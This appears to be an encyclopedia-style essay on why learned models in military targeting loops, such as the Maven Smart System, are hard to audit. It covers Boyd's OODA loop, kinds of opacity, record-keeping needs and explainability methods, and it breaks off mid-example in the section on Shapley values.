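# The black-box problem in military decision loops and its consequences for accountability

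## The decision loop, learned models and the meaning of "black box"

The black-box problem in military decision-making is the difficulty of finding out why a learned model produced an output that somebody acted on. A learned model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers fitted to training data instead of rules written by a person, and today it is usually a deep neural network. Armed forces use such models to pick out vehicles in drone footage, merge reports from many sensors and rank possible targets. The Maven Smart System, a US military targeting platform, is a well-known example. Staff can inspect a model's inputs and outputs, but they cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. An investigator who later asks why a certain building was on the target list may find only a score, such as 0.87.

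Whether anyone answers for the strike depends partly on that missing step and partly on more ordinary problems: stale data, haste, secrecy and records that nobody kept. Telling these causes apart requires a description of the decision process and the models' place in it. Military writers mostly take theirs from John Boyd (1927–1997), a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, who described decision-making in conflict as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop.

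### Boyd's loop

Observation brings in information from outside, orientation turns it into a view of what is going on, decision picks a response, and action changes the situation, which the next observation takes in. Boyd used the phrase "OODA loop" from the mid-1970s, but according to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, a post on Slightly East of New, a website about his ideas, he still described a plain sequence in 1989 and sketched the full loop only in the 1990s.

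Air University's *Errata* to his collected briefings show the corrected sketch. "Decision" is also labelled "hypothesis", and "action" is also labelled "test". A commander who sends a company across a bridge is acting on the hypothesis that the far bank is clear, and the crossing tests it. Feedback returns from both steps to observation. Two more arrows, marked "implicit guidance and control", lead from orientation directly to observation and to action. For example, a sentry's expectations guide where they look, and a trained pilot turns away from a missile without making a separate decision.

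The orientation box contains cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experience, new information, and the analysis and synthesis that combine them. In his slides on command and control, online as *Organic Design* (2026), Boyd called orientation the *Schwerpunkt*, a German military term for the point of main effort. He reasoned, in a passage that Slightly East of New (2014) quotes in full, that orientation shapes how people observe, decide and act, and so shapes the present loops, which in turn shape later orientation. Suppose two crews have the same data on a radar track that leaves a civil air corridor and descends. A crew that expects an attack would see an attacker, while one that has watched late airliners cut the same corner all week would see an airliner.

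The popular version of the theory leaves most of this out and holds that the faster side wins. Boyd is partly responsible for this reading, since he urged commanders to work at a higher tempo than their opponents. The idea grew out of air combat, where he had noticed that the prototype of the F-16 beat a rival of similar predicted performance because it could switch between manoeuvres more quickly. Brown and Osinga (2025), in *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals*, call the reading incomplete. They point out that Boyd never drew the simple four-box circle that made it popular, and that he cared more about relative tempo and changes of rhythm than about absolute speed, since an enemy can learn the pattern of a constant speed. Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* gives an artificial case in which side B has the inherently faster loop but side A holds the initiative, because A can monitor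 B's orientation and B cannot monitor A's. A model that saves minutes but distorts a force's picture of the situation leads it to the wrong target sooner.

Some critics object to more than the popular version of the loop. Brown and Osinga report J. P. Storr's complaint that real headquarters contain no such loop, since many decision processes run at once at different levels. They reply that Boyd expected nested loops, with quick ones at lower levels working inside slower ones above. They also report the charge that Boyd carried an idea from the cockpit to strategy by mere analogy. Johnson (2022) partly concedes this in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, where he treats the loop as a helpful analogy for how commanders think and says that Boyd never meant it as a rigorously tested model. An analogy is enough for tracing a model's part in a strike, because that only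 requires knowing at which step an output came in and what people then did with it.

Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, sorts current technology by step. Satellites, drones and radar support observation, software for data fusion and pattern recognition handles part of orientation, simulations and decision aids support the decision, and semi-automated systems such as missile defences carry out the action. He treats a loop that runs with little human oversight as still a forecast. Johnson worries about orientation because it draws on experience and a grasp of context that he thinks machine learning cannot supply, especially in new situations. The line between human and machine abilities may be less sharp than he suggests, but orientation still seems to be a vulnerable step. A label such as "armed man" is an interpretation, but it looks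 like an observation to the commander who receives it.

### From an image to a score

McQuillan's *Algorithmic paranoia and conviviality* uses a straight line through scattered points as a basic model of how machine learning finds a pattern. Suppose each point represents a vehicle, with its length on the horizontal axis and its weight on the vertical axis. The method of least squares finds the line that minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. Two numbers, a slope and a starting height, describe that line. A slope of 2 means that each extra metre of length goes with two extra tonnes of weight, on average.

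A neural network also fits numbers to data, but it uses far more of them, arranged in layers. A tiny network might take an image of four pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and return a score for "vehicle". Two units, A and B, sit between the pixels and the score. Each unit multiplies each brightness by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative.

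| Pixel | Brightness | Weight into A | Weight into B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.9 | 1.2 | −0.5 |
| Top right | 0.1 | −0.7 | 1.1 |
| Bottom left | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Bottom right | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| Constant | | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| **Total** | | **1.35** | **0.16** |

The last step weights the two totals and subtracts a constant: 1.5 × 1.35 − 2.0 × 0.16 − 0.6 = 1.105. A standard function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts this result, z, into a score between 0 and 1, in this case 0.75. If the operators have set the threshold at 0.7, the system marks the patch as a vehicle.

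Training sets the weights, which start as random numbers. The training program runs a labelled image through the network, compares the score with the label, works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the error, and adjusts the weight accordingly. It repeats this with thousands or millions of images. Nobody specifies what unit A should stand for.

All of this arithmetic can be inspected. If a commander asks why the patch scored 0.75, an engineer can show the multiplications, but the commander wants a different kind of reason, such as that the object has tracks or a gun barrel. The engineer can still find something close to that in the toy network. Unit A has positive weights on the left and negative ones on the right, so it responds to a patch that is brighter on the left, perhaps the sunlit side of a truck. But even in this network, how much each weight matters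 depends on the patch. If the bottom-left pixel darkens from 0.8 to 0.2, B's total falls to −0.02. B then passes on zero, its four weights drop out of the final sum, and the score becomes 0.65.

A real detector may have millions of weights in dozens of layers, and most of its units take their inputs from other units instead of from pixels. Some units may respond to wheels, and others to a nameless mix of shadow, road texture and camera noise that happened to accompany vehicles in the training images. Even a full print-out of the weights would be nearly useless to an investigator on its own.

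### What makes a system opaque

People use "black box" for several different conditions, and a remedy for one may not help with another. Secrecy is the simplest of these. If a ministry classifies a system or a contractor treats its design as a trade secret, outsiders learn nothing about it, even if the program is a short list of rules. Missing records have much the same effect. Both are forms of institutional opacity, which does not depend on whether the system uses a neural network.

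A second cause of opacity is users' lack of technical knowledge, which Jenna Burrell called technical illiteracy in a 2016 paper on machine-learning systems that shaped much of the later discussion. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) adopts her point that opacity can depend on users as well as systems. It calls a system opaque *in practice* when the system can be understood in principle but its actual users cannot manage to understand it. Training users helps only up to a point. An expert who could follow any single connection in a model still cannot work through all of them, and when developers retrain a model every few weeks, a new version may replace it before anyone has finished reviewing the old one.

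Wood and Rebera call a system opaque *in principle* when no human, not even its developers, can understand it. They say this could be because the mathematics or natural laws behind the system are unknown, because its layers have no meaning that people can identify, or because it rewrites its own program during operation, so nobody can be certain afterwards what code was running. They hold that virtually every model trained on a large dataset is opaque in both ways.

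"In principle" is a strong term for that list. Unknown mathematics may become known, as their own wording allows. A program that rewrites itself is opaque only if nobody stored the successive versions, which is a failure of record-keeping. The remaining item is the learned feature that matches no human concept. An auditor with a security clearance, a doctorate, plenty of time and the exact weights may still lack the terms to state what the model responded to. "Model opacity" properly refers to this problem and to the model's scale.

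Plenty of military software does not have the black-box problem. Wood and Rebera set aside symbolic AI because its explicit rules generally make it transparent, and they allow that some small learned models are transparent too. Many older autonomous weapons also follow explicit rules. A ship's defensive gun such as the American Phalanx checks radar tracks against set criteria, including speed and course. If it fires at the wrong object, an engineer with the rules and the recorded track can work out which conditions the object met. A weapon can therefore be autonomous without being opaque. Analysts can also use opaque models that are not connected to any weapon.

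### Support, autonomy and answerability

A decision support system is software that gathers, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) recounts that militaries have had such systems since the 1970s. The early ones relied on intricate decision trees, and training on data has since replaced much of the rule-writing. Wood and colleagues place these systems in the first three steps of Boyd's loop, where they sift raw intelligence, assemble a common picture and rank courses of action. A single product can mix learned and hand-written parts. Palantir, an American data company, describes its MetaConstellation platform as combining learned models, which detect objects and read text, with alerts that go off when events satisfy a rule the user has set. An auditor could understand the rule at a glance and still be unable to explain why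 the model detected the event that triggered the alert.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Wood and Rebera illustrate the difference this makes by comparing two uses of the same opaque detector. In the first, it flags an unarmed man as a threat; a guard reviews the video, finds no weapon, and nothing more happens. In the second, the detector is part of a weapon, which may open fire before anyone has looked, possibly beyond the range at which an operator could call it off. The contrast is real, but the error in the first case is easy to catch because it is visible on the video. If the system had flagged the man because of his telephone contacts, the guard would have learned very little from the footage.

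With a human in the loop, the system cannot go on to the next step until somebody approves it, whereas with a human on the loop, it goes on by itself under the supervision of somebody who can step in. "Loop" here means the machine's control cycle, which may cover only part of Boyd's loop. Neither arrangement guarantees control. Wood and Rebera note that the person may understand the system poorly, be unable to monitor every step, or be too slow. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, can turn approval into a formality.

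Predicting how well a model will perform is also different from explaining why it gave a particular output. Tests may show that a detector finds 95 of every 100 tanks in desert imagery, and a commander can plan around that figure without knowing why the detector missed the other five. Conversely, accident investigators often explain failures that nobody could have foreseen. Wood and Rebera argue that opacity makes systems less predictable for their users, which is most plausible where conditions differ from those of the tests.

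An audit reconstructs what information, model outputs and human judgments led to an action, well enough to find the errors and the people answerable for them. Much of the work concerns provenance, the recorded origin, date and processing history of a piece of data or a recommendation. Auditors can use these records to establish, without examining the model's internal workings, that an analyst relied on a three-year-old photograph.

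Responsibility concerns whether a person deserves blame, given what she knew, intended and could control. Accountability means that an actor must explain its conduct to a forum, such as a court or a parliamentary inquiry, that can judge it and impose consequences. Either can exist without the other. A minister may resign over a strike he knew nothing about, while a plainly reckless officer may never face a hearing because the file is secret. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when harm seems to call for blame but no person can justly be blamed. An accountability gap is broader and exists whenever nobody has to answer for the harm, whether or not somebody is to blame.

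## Why a loop containing learned models is hard to audit

Auditors trace a strike backwards from the explosion to the order, then to the commander's picture of the situation, and then to the sensor data. When staff officers did all the work in between, most stages left a document or someone to question. Learned models now do part of the work at every step of Boyd's loop. These models usually leave a number, a label or a paragraph of fluent text, but sometimes they leave no record at all.

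The Maven Smart System is a useful case to follow through the loop because officials have described parts of it in public. Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that started in 2017 with models for finding objects in drone footage. The Maven Smart System is the platform, built mainly by Palantir, that displays those models' detections on a map along with many other feeds. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), distinguishes the two. Auditors have to do the same, because a wrong label on the screen may come from one organisation's model and be displayed by another organisation's software.

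Public evidence about Maven is uneven. Some comes from officials speaking on the record, and much of the rest comes from *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, which Kraus (2026) reviews in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. Kraus notes that the programme's budget is secret and that journalists have for years been unable to learn about it through freedom-of-information requests. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the US war against Iran, which began in February 2026.

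### What each step leaves behind

At the observation step, computer-vision models scan satellite images and drone video for objects such as tanks, aircraft and rocket launchers. The platform draws a yellow box around each possible target and a blue outline around friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other places that forces must not strike. Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, confirmed in February 2024 that these models had helped narrow down the targets of more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. In Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*, she added that the models helped to find targets but did not verify them, and that a person checked the result of every step involving AI.

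A detection can leave a good record if the software stores the video frame, the box, the label and the score. Footage in which the model found nothing usually leaves a worse one. Auditors who ask why nobody noticed a bus outside a target need the frames that no analyst opened because they contained no box. Even a detection that led directly to an attack can stay hidden from the public for years. During a 2019 raid in Syria, a Maven model detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two farm workers and maimed a third. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, cites Manson's book for the model's role and says the book first made that role public, seven years after the raid. The number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven's algorithms assisted is still secret.

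Orientation involves merging the feeds, which means working out which records concern the same thing. Central Command's version of the platform drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Manson. For example, a radar might pick up a moving vehicle, a camera model might label a truck, and a militia member's phone might send a signal, all within 50 metres and two minutes. Fusion software may combine the three records into one object, a militia truck. If the phone's owner was only walking past, that identification is wrong. Auditors can discover the mistake only if the database has kept the links between the merged object and the original records.

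Language models process these merged data. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, told Manson that they could take in thousands of detections, find patterns over time and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions. Until 2026 the platform used Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic. Summaries easily lose qualifications. A box labelled "possible launcher" with a score of 0.62 can become "a launcher at the site" in a briefing, and a commander who reads only the briefing has no reason to check the box. SoylentNews (2026) reposted remarks in which the NGA's director, Frank Whitworth, said that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders fully machine-generated intelligence, with "no human hands" in that product. Auditors would have no author to question about such a report.

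At the decision step, the system proposes aircraft or launchers for a strike, and the user compares them by distance, fuel and time to target. One such function, the "AI Asset Tasking Recommender", also suggests munitions (Tom's Hardware, *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, 2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that users could now identify a target, develop a course of action and carry it out in one system instead of the eight or nine they had needed before. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders could also have the system list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance, though he doesn't attribute this to any official. Moore said that in exercises in late 2023, an earlier recommendation engine "frequently fell short" of humans in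 proposing the order of attack or the best weapon.

An item's position in a ranking depends on the other items in the list. If a system ranked a bridge third at 14:05, auditors need the data on every candidate at that time, including those ranked too low to appear on the screen. They can recompute the order if it follows a fixed formula for distance, fuel and time, but if it comes from a learned model, they have to run the same model again.

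The action stage produces the most visible result but can leave the poorest record of how a weapon found its target. The platform can pass coordinates straight to the unit that fires, and that transfer is easy to log. In one exercise, according to the U.S. Department of War, a rocket artillery unit received its targeting data through Maven while it was deploying by air. But Wood and colleagues also discuss "last mile targeting", in which a weapon with limited autonomy, or one that has lost contact with its operator, uses its own model to steer towards the target. The explosion destroys the last camera images unless the weapon has already transmitted them, which is unlikely if it has lost contact. After the strike, users watch its effects through the same feeds. According to Klare, the system can then review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes.

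### Accuracy in unfamiliar conditions

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven date from 2024. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting of that year, states that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time in tests, against 84 per cent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps, the US Army unit that first tried the platform for targeting. Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps's deputy commander, gave the platform a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*. CSIS writes that the system has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024 but gives no newer accuracy figure, so the old figures are weak evidence of Maven's accuracy in the war in Iran.

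The models also did worse outside deserts, because their training images came largely from deserts. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that models with a success rate of 70 per cent in Afghanistan reached only 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. Snow in Ukraine and Russian tanks that had lost their turrets also caused problems.

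A model produces a score for any image, however strange, and the score does not necessarily fall when the background changes from sand to leaves. An operator may therefore see a score of 0.9 beside a mistake that the developers could have predicted. To find out whether this happened, auditors have to compare the scene of the strike with the training data, or at least with a good description of them. An overall success rate helps little with this and is also ambiguous. A rate of 60 per cent could mean that the model misses 40 of every 100 tanks, without showing how many buses it misclassifies as tanks.

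### Two confirmations from one source

False alarms matter most when real targets are rare. In a hypothetical city of 10,000 buildings, 100 are military. A detector finds 90 per cent of the military buildings and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. That gives 90 correct flags and 99 wrong ones (1 per cent of 9,900). Although the detector's error rates look low, only about 48 per cent of its flags are right.

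The usual remedy is a second check. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first detector but makes its mistakes independently. It confirms 90 per cent of the 90 flagged military buildings, or 81, and 1 per cent of the 99 flagged civilian ones, or about one. The share of correct flags rises to about 99 per cent, but the check drops nine more military buildings. If the second check merely reads the first detector's data, it confirms all 189 flags and the share stays at 48 per cent, yet the operator's screen shows the same two confirmations as it would with an independent check.

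| Checks | Military buildings flagged | Civilian buildings flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| Detector and independent check | 81 | 1 | 99% |
| Detector and check with 20 shared errors | 81 | 21 | 80% |
| Detector and check that reads the same data | 90 | 99 | 48% |

The third row is probably closer to most real cases. In it, 20 of the 99 civilian buildings have a roof vent that misleads both checks, and the second check assesses the other 79 independently. Those 20 buildings are enough to lower the share from 99 to 80 per cent.

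Models that seem to corroborate one another may not be independent. Two models may examine the same satellite photograph. They may also be built from the same large model, because developers often adapt an existing model to a new task. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) point out in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* that this adaptation changes only a small part of the network, so weaknesses in the original are likely to survive in every model adapted from it. A language model can also look like a second opinion. CSIS describes an example in which Palantir's platform took in detections from an outside AI system and made them available to language-model assistants for questions and analysis. If an assistant then reports "signs of military activity", it may only be repeating the detections in other words.

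Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* is a fictional story, but Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, says that advanced militaries already use the technology in it. In the story, a phone enters an area under surveillance and sends a suspicious message, and telecoms records link the phone to a man called Christo. The system also counts six calls to members of the opposing army against him. The phone's location, the message and the calls appear as separate pieces of evidence, but all three concern the wrong man if somebody else has been carrying the phone.

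Auditors who find two confirmations in a file therefore need to trace both back to their sources. They also need to know where the operators pointed the detector. If 1,000 of the 10,000 buildings had been military, as might happen near a large base, the same detector would have produced 900 correct flags and 90 wrong ones, so 91 per cent of its flags would have been right. A commander who got used to the system near the base could easily trust it too much in the city.

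### Scores without evidence, and outputs that return as inputs

The same Airwars story illustrates how a score can replace the evidence behind it. The system rates residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the opposing army, and anyone with seven or more counts as a member. Christo scores exactly seven. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence but opens only part of it before confirming the rating. The system then writes a report for the unit's command. If the report says only that Christo is a confirmed member, the commander cannot tell that he barely reached the threshold or that the analyst read only part of the evidence.

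Auditors also cannot tell from the score of seven what produced it. Another resident may have the same score because of his relatives, his route to work and a mistranslated joke, just as many different image patches could produce the toy network's score of 0.75. The fictional system logs the evidence available for each rating, which helps, but it doesn't record which of that evidence the analyst read.

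An output becomes even harder to trace when it is reused as an input. Boyd observed that present loops shape later orientation, and software can make this happen within minutes. For example, a building that the detector flagged by mistake may be recorded in the damage report as a destroyed military site. When the system draws up new targets from such reports, the garage next door can look suspicious because it is close to that supposed site.

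Retraining spreads the error further. Maven's interface lets people confirm or reject the labels its models assign. Suppose hurried analysts accept all 189 flags from the invented city, and developers use them to train the next version. More than half of the buildings labeled as confirmed military sites in the new training set would then be civilian, and the next version would probably flag more buildings like them. After several rounds of this, auditors would find many entries that agreed with one another and would have to work out which ones came from a new observation.

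### Running the model again

One way to investigate a strange output is to give the same model the same input again, but this is possible only if somebody still has the model. Maven's history suggests that this can't be assumed. According to Kraus, the programme kept using Google's algorithms after Google's contract ended in 2019, while another company maintained them. Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work.

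A political dispute ended Claude's use in the platform. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms restricting Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to move away from Claude within six months. An inquiry into a strike from the first weeks of the Iran war could easily last longer than that. Auditors would need Claude's original answer, or a stored copy of the original version along with the software around it, because they could not learn what Claude wrote at the time by putting the same question to its successor.

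Even the original version can give different outputs for identical inputs. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a model assigns 55 per cent to "depot", 30 per cent to "workshop" and 15 per cent to "school" after the words "the building is a". Two runs would produce the same word only about 42 per cent of the time (0.55² + 0.30² + 0.15²).

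Operators can switch off the random draw so that the model always takes the most probable word. Small differences between runs may remain because computers round their results, and the order in which a busy server adds thousands of numbers can affect the last digits. These differences rarely matter, except when a score is very close to a threshold. If the threshold is 0.7, a detector's score of 0.7001 produces a flag and a score of 0.6999 does not. Auditors can repeat a run fifty times to estimate how often the model would have given the output that led to the strike. This helps them judge the system, but they depend on the log to know what the model actually produced on the day.

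### Speed

Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* reports that retired General Michael Kurilla, a former head of Central Command, said in 2026 that the command had built a system for striking over 1,000 targets every 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Other figures have weaker support. GZERO Media (2026) cites Manson as claiming that the platform could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes the goal of helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, from Probasco's 2024 policy brief *Building the Tech Coalition*. Twenty people sharing that work would have 72 seconds for each decision.

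Haste affects the audit as well as the decision, because people in a hurry do not write notes. One officer told Manson how he approved the algorithm's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." A log would show three clicks and perhaps their times, but not whether he had looked at the pictures or had slipped into automation bias. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

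Speed also reduces the number of witnesses. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, claimed that 50 to 100 people took six months to plan about 1,000 targets in the 2003 Iraq war, whereas one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) broadcast the remark, which is a sales pitch and may be exaggerated. If it is even roughly right, the new method removes dozens of people who might have objected, sent an email about a doubtful address or remembered the discussion later.

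### Johnson's objection to automating the loop

Johnson doubts how well machine learning grasps context, and he concludes that automating the loop damages orientation. Models extract patterns from past data, but an enemy in war tries to break those patterns. Johnson also doubts that planners can avoid this problem by keeping prediction for machines and judgment for humans, as many hope to, because people under stress hand over more of their thinking and armed forces fear falling behind their rivals.

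The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that a system that selects what people see, without disclosing what it left out, has power over what they take in. This limits what an inquiry can learn from testimony. A commander may testify honestly that she examined the situation and judged a building to be hostile. If the software had already hidden the signs of civilian life, her testimony can't explain the mistake, because she never saw what was left out.

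Johnson also uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of tight coupling, in which a system's parts affect each other so quickly that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. In a targeting process, the handovers between offices used to give people time to notice an error and write it down. Johnson expects that junior officers under pressure may also change an algorithm's settings without authorisation. An inquiry would then examine a configuration that no senior officer knew about. Daniels (2021) also worries about speed in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*. He thinks that the popular picture of the loop draws attention away from the quality of decisions, and that rapid action can worsen the effects of a compromised observation.

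Since Johnson wrote in 2022, language models have taken over some of the interpretive work he reserved for people. It is hard to judge from public evidence how well they do this work in war, but his point about omission applies either way, because even a very capable model leaves things out.

Defenders of automation can reply that human staffs also leave poor records, and there is good evidence for this. Before Maven, analysts sometimes gathered printouts from terminals in different places. Probasco calls the manual process "riddled with inefficiencies and the potential for errors". In Afghanistan, an earlier Palantir product showed that US forces had raided a single location at least 20 times, which apparently nobody had noticed. The American drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021 did not involve Maven. People are also unreliable about their own reasons, especially months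 later and with a career at stake. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites unnamed sources who blamed human analysts and an outdated database for the 2026 strike on a school in Minab.

The older loop was not transparent either. Software can improve on it by recording every step automatically, which no staff officer has time to do. But members of a large staff make different mistakes and can contradict each other, an advantage that logging does not replace. Feldman and colleagues warn that there is often only one "best" model for a given set of data, so many users come to depend on a single point of failure. A flaw in that model could produce the same error at every headquarters that uses it, with no conflicting result to raise suspicion.

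### The record an auditor would need

Gary Corn, a former legal counsel to the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that an inquiry into a mistaken strike would examine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output behind it. Auditors therefore have to reconstruct the situation at the moment of approval. Feldman and colleagues call for a recorded mapping of inputs that auditors can trace to actions or recommendations. Auditors also need a record of the human side of the decision, which this mapping doesn't cover.

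| Record | Contents | Questions it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Original images, signals and texts, including those without any flag | Did the data contain signs of civilians? |
| Provenance | Origin and date of each item, and every processing step | Was the map out of date? Do two confirmations have one source? |
| Model version | Stored weights, surrounding software and a description of the training data | Does a new run give the same output? Was the scene unlike the training images? |
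| Settings | Thresholds, instructions to language models, random-draw settings and area of search | Who chose the threshold, and when? |
| Outputs | All scores, labels, summaries and rankings, including rejected options | Where did "possible" disappear? |
| Operator's view | The screen as it looked, and the items the operator opened | What could the operator have known? |
| Time spent | Start and end of each review | Was there time for a real check? |
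| Reasons for approval | A short statement by a named person, written at the time | Did the decision rest on anything besides the score? |

Armed forces already handle some of this well in older systems. Feldman and colleagues describe how, on ships with the Aegis combat system, a board of officers and senior enlisted crew reviews each coming mission and prepares packages of automatic behaviour that the captain can activate. Auditors of an Aegis engagement can therefore find out who chose the settings and what the board expected. If an operator lowers a threshold with a slider mid-shift, there is no comparable record unless the software logs the change.

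Keeping a full record has drawbacks. Video takes up a lot of storage, and a file with every input and output would be valuable to enemy intelligence. At 1,000 decisions an hour, typing reasons for 20 seconds per decision would take more than a quarter of a twenty-person cell's working time, and some officers would paste in a stock phrase. A commander might reasonably ask for fuller reasons only where civilians are likely to be present.

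With such a record, auditors could trace many errors to their origin, such as an old map, two signals wrongly merged, a careless summary or a four-second review. The hardest case is when the image was recent and genuine and the analyst took her time, but the detector still scored a bakery 0.93 as a weapons store. The auditors could reproduce that score without learning what in the image caused it.

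## Methods for explaining target detectors and classifiers

Auditors who can reproduce the bakery's score of 0.93 still need to find out what in the image produced it. Explainability methods are either techniques applied to a finished model to explain its outputs, commonly called "post-hoc", or models whose workings people can read directly, called "ante-hoc" (Mohan, 2022, *Managing Expectations*). According to Preece, Armstrong and Ashelford (2018), in *Hows and Whys of Artificial Intelligence for Public Sector Decisions*, early work on expert systems made a similar distinction between "how" requests, which called for a trace of the program's steps, and "why" requests, which called for a rationale. Post-hoc explanations of neural networks are closer to the rationale. They can look convincing without being faithful, which means reporting what actually drove the output.

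### Heat maps

The gradient of a score with respect to a pixel measures how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The same calculation that training uses to adjust the weights gives the gradients for all pixels at once, and a saliency map highlights the pixels with the largest gradients. The toy network that gave a four-pixel patch a score of 0.75 is small enough to check by hand. For each pixel, the last column below shows the score with only that pixel painted black.

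| Pixel | Brightness | Gradient of the score | Score with this pixel black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.9 | +0.52 | 0.20 |
| Top right | 0.1 | −0.61 | 0.81 |
| Bottom left | 0.8 | +0.14 | 0.59 |
| Bottom right | 0.2 | −0.41 | 0.82 |

The top-right pixel has the largest gradient because brightening it would lower the score quickly. But it is already nearly black, so blacking it out completely changes the score by only 0.06. The top-left pixel is the one that keeps the score up. The gradient measures sensitivity to a small change, while blacking out a pixel measures what its brightness contributed, so two correct maps of one decision can highlight different pixels.

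Grad-CAM, a very common refinement, uses gradients from deeper in the network. Late layers of an image network hold many small grids, each recording how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. To explain a detection, the software computes the gradient of its class score with respect to every cell of every grid. It averages these gradients to get one weight per grid, adds up the weighted grids, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the result to cover the image. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) recounts that an older method, class activation mapping, worked only for networks with a particular kind of final layer.

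Grad-CAM produces coarse maps. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) uses it to check a hand-sign classifier, but each cell of the map covers 16 by 16 pixels, which is too large to separate one finger from another. A truck in a satellite image may fit inside one such cell. Ecologists have the same difficulty with animals in aerial photographs, so *On Thin Ice* (2025) applies two variants, HiResCAM and LayerCAM, which keep more spatial detail by multiplying gradients and feature maps cell by cell instead of averaging the gradients first.

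If the map of the bakery centred on a roof vent, auditors would know which part of the image to investigate, but not whether the detector had responded to the vent's shape, its shadow or its contrast with the roof.

### Hiding parts of the input

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", needs no access to the inside of the model. It approximates the model near one particular image with a simple weighted sum. The software divides the image into patches, perhaps 40 for the bakery, and makes many copies in which it blanks out a random selection of them. It runs the detector on every copy and then finds the weights w that minimise

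Σₖ πₖ [f(xₖ) − (w₀ + w₁zₖ₁ + … + w₄₀zₖ₄₀)]²

Here f(xₖ) is the detector's score for copy k, zₖⱼ is 1 if patch j is visible in that copy and 0 if it is blank, and πₖ is larger for copies that resemble the original. This is least squares again, with each copy's squared error multiplied by πₖ. A weight of 0.4 on the patch with the vent means that showing the vent adds about 0.4 to the score. But a weighted sum can't describe interactions between patches. If the detector responds to the vent only when a truck is parked beside it, no single weight for the vent is right.

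RISE also hides random parts of the image, but it skips the weighted sum and gives each pixel the average score of the copies in which that pixel was visible. Both methods run the model once per copy. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, used 1,500 copies per image for LIME and 600 for RISE. At 20 milliseconds per run, LIME would need 30 seconds, which is a third of the time per target at the rate Kurilla claimed for Central Command, though auditors have no such deadline.

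Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. In an explanation, the players are pieces of input and the winnings are the rise in the score. The share of piece i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of pieces, v(S) is the score when the model has only the pieces in group S, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i. The second bracket is what i adds to the group. The first is the proportion of all possible orders of arrival in which exactly the members of S come before i.

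In an invented example of the calculation, a model uses two pieces of evidence, a heat signature and the database label "military", to score a building as a military target.

| Evidence available to the model | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Heat signature only | 0.30 |
| Label only | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.90 |

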